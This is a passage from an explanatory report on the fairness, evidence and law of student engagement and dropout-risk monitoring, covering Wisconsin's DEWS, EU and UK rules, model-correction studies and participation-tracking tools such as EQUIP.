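The gap is 37 points, even though the system flags pupils at equal risk equally often. The system could still give flagged white pupils worse scores and so rank them ahead of flagged non-white pupils. Black graduates have the stronger complaint if a flag leads teachers to expect less of a pupil, but non-white pupils lower on the list have the stronger complaint if a flag brings tutoring.

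The example doesn't show that unequal risk caused the whole gap in Wisconsin. It also takes the difference in graduation rates as given, though part of that difference may come from how schools treat Black pupils. Discipline records have a similar weakness, because they depend on which pupils teachers choose to report as well as how pupils behave.

### Whether the high-risk label helped

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off. DEWS generally labelled pupils high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Pupils with predictions of 75.4% and 75.6% are practically the same, so a clear difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label and whatever help followed.

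Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

The Markup reported that DEWS had failed to improve graduation, based on a prepublication version of the research. The published paper says that DEWS may have produced a single-digit percentage increase, but that the data can't rule out zero benefit. Because the estimate is compatible with both a substantial benefit and none, it supports neither The Markup's conclusion nor a claim of success by Wisconsin. It also applies only to pupils near the cut-off. If schools gave similar help to pupils labelled moderate risk and high risk, the comparison would miss most of the benefit.

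The result also offers some evidence on whether labels become self-fulfilling, as in the feedback loop described earlier. If a high-risk label had badly discouraged pupils or their teachers, graduation should have dropped just past the cut-off. The interval makes a reduction of more than about 2 points unlikely, though extra help may have offset any harm. Pupils also may not have known their labels, so the study provides little evidence about systems that show students their own ratings.

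Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well without scoring individuals. Information about schools and districts predicted dropout almost as accurately as the full set of data, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Wisconsin was comparing pupils across very unequal and segregated districts, whereas NTU was comparing students within one university, which may explain why conduct was a better guide than background at NTU. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to places with a very different social geography.

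### What students think about monitoring

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, learned about DEWS from a reporter and described their reactions in an essay for The Markup. They don't say which labels they received. Both objected to the state's use of race. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling, and said schools should help with real needs, such as housing, instead of predicting failure.

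Townsend said the state should use the information to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas, including those she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee. Perdomo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the statistics. Townsend also described a counsellor who wouldn't recommend her for advanced classes because her grades had slipped. Encouraged by Newton and her parents, she applied anyway and enjoyed the courses. She doesn't blame DEWS for the counsellor's advice, and the episode shows that schools can underestimate students without an algorithm. According to the essay, the state removed DEWS scores from school dashboards in October 2023.

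British universities often cite evidence that students accept engagement monitoring, but some of it comes from companies that sell the software. Wonkhe ran a student survey in 2023 with Solutionpath, which then provided the StREAM monitoring software. Maxwell, writing for StREAM's current owner, calls it "our" research and says that students found engagement a meaningful concept and were comfortable judging which behaviours count as engagement. Students could be comfortable making that judgement without being comfortable with a university monitoring those behaviours. Maxwell gives no figures for either, and no breakdown by disability or by whether students come from the UK or abroad.

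Those differences matter because a flag can have different consequences for different students. A British student may get only a friendly call, but at Swansea a flag can also bring an international student to the attention of visa compliance staff. A student with a chronic illness might welcome a call, or might resent having to explain the same absence again. A survey could show high overall approval even if most students in these smaller groups objected.

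The independent studies of data sharing described earlier, one of 369 people and the other at Michigan, give a more cautious picture. But neither reliably compares responses by disability or domicile, and their questions covered data use in general or hypothetical terms, not a monitoring system that students had experienced.

### The law in late 2026

European, British and American laws cover different parts of these systems. Whether some of them apply depends on the signal, while for others it depends on how a school or university uses the result.

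| Rule | What it covers | What it mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Emotions inferred from faces, voices or other biometric data | Logins, clicks, written posts and counts of spoken turns |
| EU high-risk rules | AI that evaluates learning, decides access or level, or detects cheating | Alerts that only suggest contacting a student |
| UK Equality Act | Any signal, if its use unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group | Quietness unconnected with a protected characteristic |
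| US constitutional limits on race | Public bodies that treat students differently by race | Participation signals used without race |

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to emotion recognition that infers students' interest or attention, but not to software that only tracks where an exam candidate is looking. The ban's scope can seem arbitrary, because a school can't use a camera to detect boredom in a pupil's face, but software that infers boredom from errors and hint requests, as the MATHia detectors did, probably falls outside the ban.

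The EU AI Act classes some educational AI as high risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. This category includes models that evaluate what students have learned or decide which level of course they can take. It does not clearly include an engagement dashboard that prompts a phone call, and a simple scoring rule written entirely by people, like the one in the Moodle plugin, may not count as AI under the Act.

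These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, which would include most student monitoring software, is 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The ban on inferring emotions remains in force during the delay.

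The amendments may also make fairness audits easier. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a provision in the political agreement that lets organisations process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, including in systems outside the high-risk category. This would help a university test an engagement dashboard for bias against disabled students, but the university would still need to have the data.

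Britain has no equivalent ban on inferring emotions. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts a protected group, such as disabled students or an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage and the university can't justify it. Universities must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. A student whose social anxiety amounts to a disability could therefore challenge a rule that penalises silence, but one who prefers to listen probably could not. Data protection law gives students rights over significant decisions made solely by software, but those rights may not apply if a member of staff makes the decision, as at NTU.

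The United States has no general federal ban on emotion recognition in education, though New York State prohibited facial recognition in its schools in 2023. A system like DEWS, which used race directly, faces a strict constitutional standard. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told The Markup that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout could be such an interest, but the state would find it harder to defend using race if the labels didn't help.

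That test would not apply to a system that counts only clicks. Federal civil rights law prohibits racial discrimination in schools that receive federal money, but since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, students who sue under it have had to prove that the discrimination was intentional. Showing that false flag rates are unequal would not be enough. Disabled students have separate rights to reasonable changes, which could include another way to show participation.

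## Trials of remedies

Courts and regulators can stop a university from using an unfair system, but developers and universities have to repair it. Developers can change a model's training data, the model itself or the signals it uses, and universities can change how they act on the results. Researchers have tested changes to data and models mainly on stored records, where the changes did not affect how much help students received. They have tried some of the other remedies in classrooms, usually on a small scale.

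### Rebalancing the training data

A model trained mostly on data from one kind of student may make worse predictions about the others. A common response is oversampling, or copying randomly chosen records from the smaller groups until the groups are closer in size. In *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing the groups.

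Developers can rebalance data by demographic group, including combinations such as women from a particular country, or by how students work, regardless of their demographics. In the second method, a program sorts students with similar activity into clusters, and the developers copy records from the small clusters. In the game TugLet, for example, one cluster of pupils experimented systematically before answering, while another never experimented and relied on trial and error. The researchers reason that demographic rebalancing only works if the members of a group behave alike, so it may be better to rebalance behaviour directly. In principle, this could help a student who downloads everything on Monday, whatever their gender.

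They tested both methods on stored data from 264 middle school pupils who had played TugLet and 191 students in a university algebra course with online videos and quizzes. The models predicted who would need help. The table shows the difference in miss rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | No rebalancing | Rebalanced by combined demographic groups | Rebalanced by behaviour |
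|---|---|---|---|
| TugLet, boys and girls | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| TugLet, two schools | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Algebra, men and women | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Algebra, two countries | 16 | 2 | 9 |

Neither method made the models noticeably less accurate. The AUC for TugLet stayed close to its original 0.68, and the AUC for the algebra course, originally 0.63, improved with both methods. Rebalancing by a single characteristic was riskier. Rebalancing the algebra data by gender alone reduced the gender gap from 13 points to 7 but widened the gap between countries from 16 points to 26.

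These results are promising but uncertain. Only about 28 women in the algebra course failed, so each of the ten rounds of testing included about three of them, and the women's miss rate had a standard deviation of 38 points between rounds. The researchers also tried several ways of copying records and reported the one with the smallest average gaps by gender and by school or country, so a fresh test would probably find larger gaps, as happened with the DIPSER attention models, whose fairness penalty stopped working on new students. Choosing the best version this way required demographic data, so a university without such data could rebalance by behaviour but couldn't make the same choice. In the algebra course, behavioural rebalancing also widened the gender gap in false flags.

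### Correcting the model

Other corrections adjust how a model learns or change its predictions afterwards. Stinar and Bosch, in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, applied four of them to three models that predicted Texas school test results. This study also used stored data, and it did not involve participation signals. Measures of fairness improved by 22% on average, but seven of the twelve corrected models ranked students worse than chance. For the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, one correction cut the difference between groups in predicted passes from 62 percentage points to 11. It also lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.52, which is barely better than guessing and too low to direct help to the right students in any group.

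Results worse than chance may mean that the corrections were applied incorrectly, so such results are weak evidence against corrections in general. But Stinar and Bosch rightly warn that a correction can send help to students who don't need it and withhold it from those who do. Correcting for one group can also affect others. When Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Unseen*, adjusted a model that detects depression to treat first-generation college students more fairly, the model seemed to become less fair by gender and sexual orientation.

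### The cost of removing a group difference

Some developers go further and remove the difference between groups' average predictions. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated the least this can cost when the model can't see which group a student belongs to:

minimum extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² ÷ R².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the fractions of students in the two groups. Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions in the best model that uses the same information. R² measures how well that information predicts a student's group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The error is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes.

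Suppose 33.5% of students come from deprived areas, the best model gives them a 10-point lower chance of passing on average, and R² is 0.10. The minimum extra error is

0.665 × 0.335 × 0.10² ÷ 0.10 ≈ 0.022.

The 0.022 is an average of squared changes, so a typical prediction has to move by about √0.022, or 15 percentage points, to remove a 10-point gap. The change is this large because the model isn't given students' backgrounds, so whether a student comes from a deprived area has to be estimated from their record. The smallest correction that removes the gap raises or lowers a student's predicted chance of passing according to how closely their record resembles those of students from such areas. In this example, a student whose record suggests a 60% chance of coming from a deprived area gains 26.5 points, even if they actually come from a rich one. A student with a 20% chance loses 13.5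 points. If the model were given each student's group, removing the same gap would require an average squared change of only about 0.002. Removing half the gap requires a quarter of the average squared change needed to remove all of it.

Hounzinhin and colleagues tested the removal on stored data from the Open University and two online mathematics platforms, ASSISTments and Eedi. For one version of each analysis, the table compares the gaps in students' actual performance with the gaps the altered models predicted.

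| Data | Groups | Actual gap | Predicted gap after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Schools with higher and lower results | 5.7 points | 0.04 points |
| Eedi | Pupils eligible for financial support and others | 8.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Open University | Students from deprived areas and others | 4.7 points | 0.06 points |

The altered models predicted almost no gap, but the students' results were still unequal. The models also became less accurate, mainly because the information that distinguished the groups was largely the same information that showed what students knew.

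The researchers then trained a neural network to predict whether Eedi pupils would answer their next question correctly. Erasing the group signal inside the network left 61% of the predicted gap, because the network also used the topic of the next question, and the two groups were given different topics. Correcting the final predictions removed nearly all of the gap, but it lowered the AUC by 0.077 from 0.719 and raised the squared error by 0.021. The correction also worked on new classes in four of five tests, but in the other it overshot and reversed about a fifth of the gap. For new ASSISTments schools, the researchers' checks showed that the data could not support an estimate of how much accuracy the correction would lose. Applying it there anyway raised the squared error by 0.26 in one test.

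A correction that hides a real gap can reduce the help given to students who are behind. Suppose a tutoring program offers help to anyone whose predicted chance of success is below 65%. A student with a true chance of 60% would get help from an accurate model, but not from a corrected one that predicts 68%. A program that ends practice once a student seems to have mastered a topic would also stop too early for this student.

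This argument depends on the gap being real. A wrong answer to a mathematics question is fairly good evidence that a pupil needs practice, but a low engagement rating may only show that a student is quiet. In the invented class of 1,000, quiet and talkative students were equally engaged, so removing the difference in their scores would correct a mistake. Setting separate limits for the two groups did this. But if the labels came from an observer who shared the system's bias, the formula would count the correction as extra error. A developer therefore needs to know what causes a gap before deciding whether to remove it.

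Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping predictions accurate and making decisions about help fair. They tested this on simulated students in a tutoring program. Giving 9% to 14% more help in total, mainly to the group that was behind, narrowed the knowledge gap without lowering either group's average. Simply adding help for that group worked about as well as a more elaborate method, or better. Removing group information did little harm when the program aimed only to raise average knowledge and gave the same total amount of help. The harm therefore depends on how a program uses its predictions.

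### Measuring more and asking students

None of these corrections helps much if the signal contains little information about quiet students. A university could count more forms of participation, such as written answers, raised hands and reading without posting. A student who says nothing in a seminar but sends the tutor a careful question afterwards would get some credit. But a longer list can also add new ways for students to lose credit. In the questionnaire for the vision-language model, for example, both fidgeting and sitting still could count against a student.

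Students' own reports would add information that the logs lack. In Winter's study of a Moodle course, log data explained at most 13% of the variation in self-reported effort, though some of the unexplained variation may be error. The reports' usefulness would depend on what the university did with them. A student might answer honestly if the answers led to an offer of tutoring, but would have good reason to exaggerate their effort if the answers went to visa compliance staff.

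A university could also ask flagged students what is going on before recording a judgement. At Nottingham Trent, support callers reached fewer than half of the students they were due to phone, which suggests that most flagged students would still have no answer on record.

Lastly, a system could report "not enough data" when the record doesn't justify a judgement. In the invented class, the system might flag only students who score below 7 and refer those who score between 7 and 10 to a tutor for a conversation.

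| | Flag everyone below 10 | Flag below 7, ask from 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged students flagged | 199 | 28 |
| Engaged quiet students flagged | 104 | 24 |
| Disengaged students flagged | 218 | 104 |
| Students to talk to | 0 | 286 |

At ten minutes each, the conversations would take about 48 hours. They would be worthwhile only if tutors could distinguish the 171 engaged students in this group from the 114 disengaged ones. The change would not help the 32 disengaged talkative students who score above 10. It would also need a separate rule for students with no usable record, since a score of zero could mean no study or no data.

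All of this evidence is indirect. Nottingham Trent compared ways of contacting students, not ways of judging them, and the calculation uses a hypothetical class. A direct trial would randomly assign courses to the usual flags or to one of these alternatives, then check a sample of the judgements by interviewing students privately, including some whom neither system had flagged.

### Showing teachers whom they call on

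Teachers can also use participation data to examine their teaching instead of rating students. Daniel Reinholz and Niral Shah developed EQUIP, a free web application in which an observer clicks on a student's name each time that student contributes to a lesson. The teacher then sees who spoke and what kinds of question they were asked, broken down by student, seat and characteristics such as race, gender or disability.

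*Not Another Bias Workshop* (Reinholz, Reid and Shah, 2022) describes university instructors who met in small groups for about five hours a semester to discuss their results. Brian, a mathematics instructor with more than a decade of experience teaching for racial equity, expected participation to be fairly even. The data repeatedly showed that three Filipino men were being left out, and he began checking on them during group work. Accounts like this show how the tool can draw attention to students a teacher has overlooked, but they come from the instructors themselves and don't measure how much their classes changed.

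In a later study, *Equity in practice*, Reinholz, Moschetti and colleagues tracked who spoke in the classes of three instructors who used EQUIP data and a technique called assigning competence. With this technique, the instructor notices a useful idea from a student whom others may regard as less capable, and tells the class exactly what was good about it. The researchers observed four lessons in each class and grouped students by how much they participated compared with their classmates.

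| | Moved to a higher group | Did not | Share who moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited by the instructor | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| Not credited | 22 | 44 | 33% |

The paper describes the credited students as nearly four times as likely to increase their participation, but that figure is an odds ratio, (13 ÷ 7) ÷ (22 ÷ 44) = 3.7. In probability, they were about twice as likely. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), but the instructors chose whom to credit and could only credit someone who had already contributed, so some of these students might have spoken more anyway. The researchers also selected these three instructors from the 19 in the wider project because they used the technique fairly regularly.

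One of the credited students, Molly, said nothing in the first observed lesson. In the second, she showed the area above a curve with her hands, and the instructor told the class that her gesture was "exactly correct". She spoke later in that lesson and in the two that followed. A microphone would not have recorded the gesture that began her participation. The study measured participation, but not whether Molly or her classmates learned more calculus.

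*Using Equity Data from Classrooms to Support Teacher Learning for Racial Equity* (Shah, Reinholz and Harris, 2023) describes a year of work with five school mathematics teachers. The teachers referred to race or gender between 45 and 169 times in meetings where they discussed EQUIP data, compared with 11 times in a meeting where they only watched videos of their lessons. The researchers don't claim that EQUIP caused the difference, and talking about race in a meeting is only a first step towards changing who speaks in class.

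Coding every lesson by hand takes time, so developers have built tools that automate it. *ClassInSight* (2024) describes a randomised trial of one such tool, Classroom Discourse Analyzer, in which teachers used productive ways of responding to pupils more often. It also mentions a pilot of TeachFX, a commercial application, that reported a 45% increase in student talk, particularly among Black and Brown students. A pilot can't rule out other causes as well as a randomised trial can, and more talk doesn't necessarily mean more learning. According to *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), earlier work shows that teachers can find automated feedback accurate and think about it at length, but there is limited evidence that they change their practice.

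An automated tool has to identify who is speaking before it can report on individual pupils. *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (2026) studies this task. If the tool confuses two voices, it could report to the teacher that a silent child is taking part.

A tool for examining teaching can also become a tool for rating students again. TeachFX's *Introducing: Equitable Classrooms* offers school and district leaders data on whose voices are heard, and describes the data as showing "how engaged every single student is". That wording again treats talk as engagement, and the leaders who receive the data may never have met the students. Reinholz and colleagues warn against using EQUIP data to evaluate or punish instructors, because doing so would destroy the trust instructors need to examine their own biases. The same warning could reasonably apply to using participation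 data to evaluate or punish students.

### Telling students how much they talk

Another approach is to show students their own share of a discussion, in the hope that talkative ones will make room and quiet ones will say more. In *Unpacking the Complexity* (2024), Ochoa, Huang and Charlton tested such a feedback system with real learners and found no measurable improvement in how evenly the learners participated. They report that most learners in earlier studies also didn't change their behaviour, even after repeated feedback, although some subgroups did. Learners understood and acted on the feedback in different ways, which made an overall effect hard to detect.

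Feedback may improve the quality of talk more than its balance. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, peer tutors used more of the recommended ways of responding after automated feedback, and their learners reasoned aloud more, but the balance of talk stayed the same. The other research the paper summarizes has mixed results. One study found that participation data made group discussions more equitable, while a systematic review of dashboards for learners found gains in participation but little effect on achievement.

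Even if such feedback worked, it could press quiet students to perform. A student who learns that she made 5% of the comments might share an idea she had held back, or she might try to improve her score by adding a remark she doesn't think is worth making. The students Severe interviewed said that participation quotas and random calling generally made them less willing to speak. Public praise has a similar risk for students who dislike attention. But leaving all quiet students alone would fail those who want to speak and can't find an opening. Private feedback to the people who dominate a discussion might create that opening without asking anything of quiet students, and a teacher can do the same by waiting longer before choosing who answers.

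### Rules for approving and contesting a system

Governance proposals concern who decides whether a university uses such a system and who answers for its mistakes. *Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) proposes a review covering lawfulness, equity, agency, governance, utility and ethics by design. In practice, a university would have to explain what educational benefit justifies collecting the data, test for uneven effects on different groups, tell students what it monitors, give them a way to contest a wrong interpretation, and name the people responsible for changing a threshold.

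One paper gives the example of an alert that scores students from 0 to 100 on four indicators: no login for seven days, two missing assignments, attendance below 75% and an average mark below 70%. An adviser contacts anyone who scores 60 or more. The paper doesn't specify how much each indicator counts, but suppose each adds 25 points. A student with a chronic illness who misses classes and studies from downloaded notes would score 50, even with good marks and every assignment submitted. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 would flag this student, which is why the paper says nobody should make such a change informally. A review might also have caught the teacher who unknowingly switched off the Moodle plugin's assessment indicator.

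The framework is a proposal that has been illustrated but not tested. Its main weakness is that it deliberately leaves the final decision open, so a university could answer every question carefully and still keep a bad system. The right to contest a flag may also help quiet students least, because they would have to know about the flag, believe that objecting is safe, and then speak up to someone in authority. An independent check of a random sample of flags would not depend on anyone complaining.

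### Doing without engagement scores

A university could also stop inferring engagement. Staff usually need to know whether a student needs help, and they can learn some of that from facts that require little interpretation, such as a missing assignment, a failed quiz or two weeks without any contact. Calling the student "disengaged" adds a claim about their state of mind that the records can't establish and that may lower a teacher's expectations. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar do not call for abandoning these systems, but their test of utility points in this direction, since a university can hardly justify collecting a measure that doesn't improve teaching, advising or support. An adviser could write, "We haven't received your last two assignments. Would you like to talk?" without giving the student an engagement score.

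Such a policy would avoid many of the problems of labels and baselines, and the EU's ban on inferring emotions already imposes part of it for cameras. But facts can be selective too, because a university still chooses which absences to notice, and a student who works offline may appear on the list. Teachers would also continue to judge students themselves, and their impressions can't be audited if they are never written down. Teachers who read about a fictional quiet child thought the child less intelligent, with no algorithm involved.

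A university that stopped looking for early signs of trouble would depend more on students asking for help, and many don't. In the Nottingham Trent trial, only about 3% of the inactive students who received an email offering a support call spoke to a caller.
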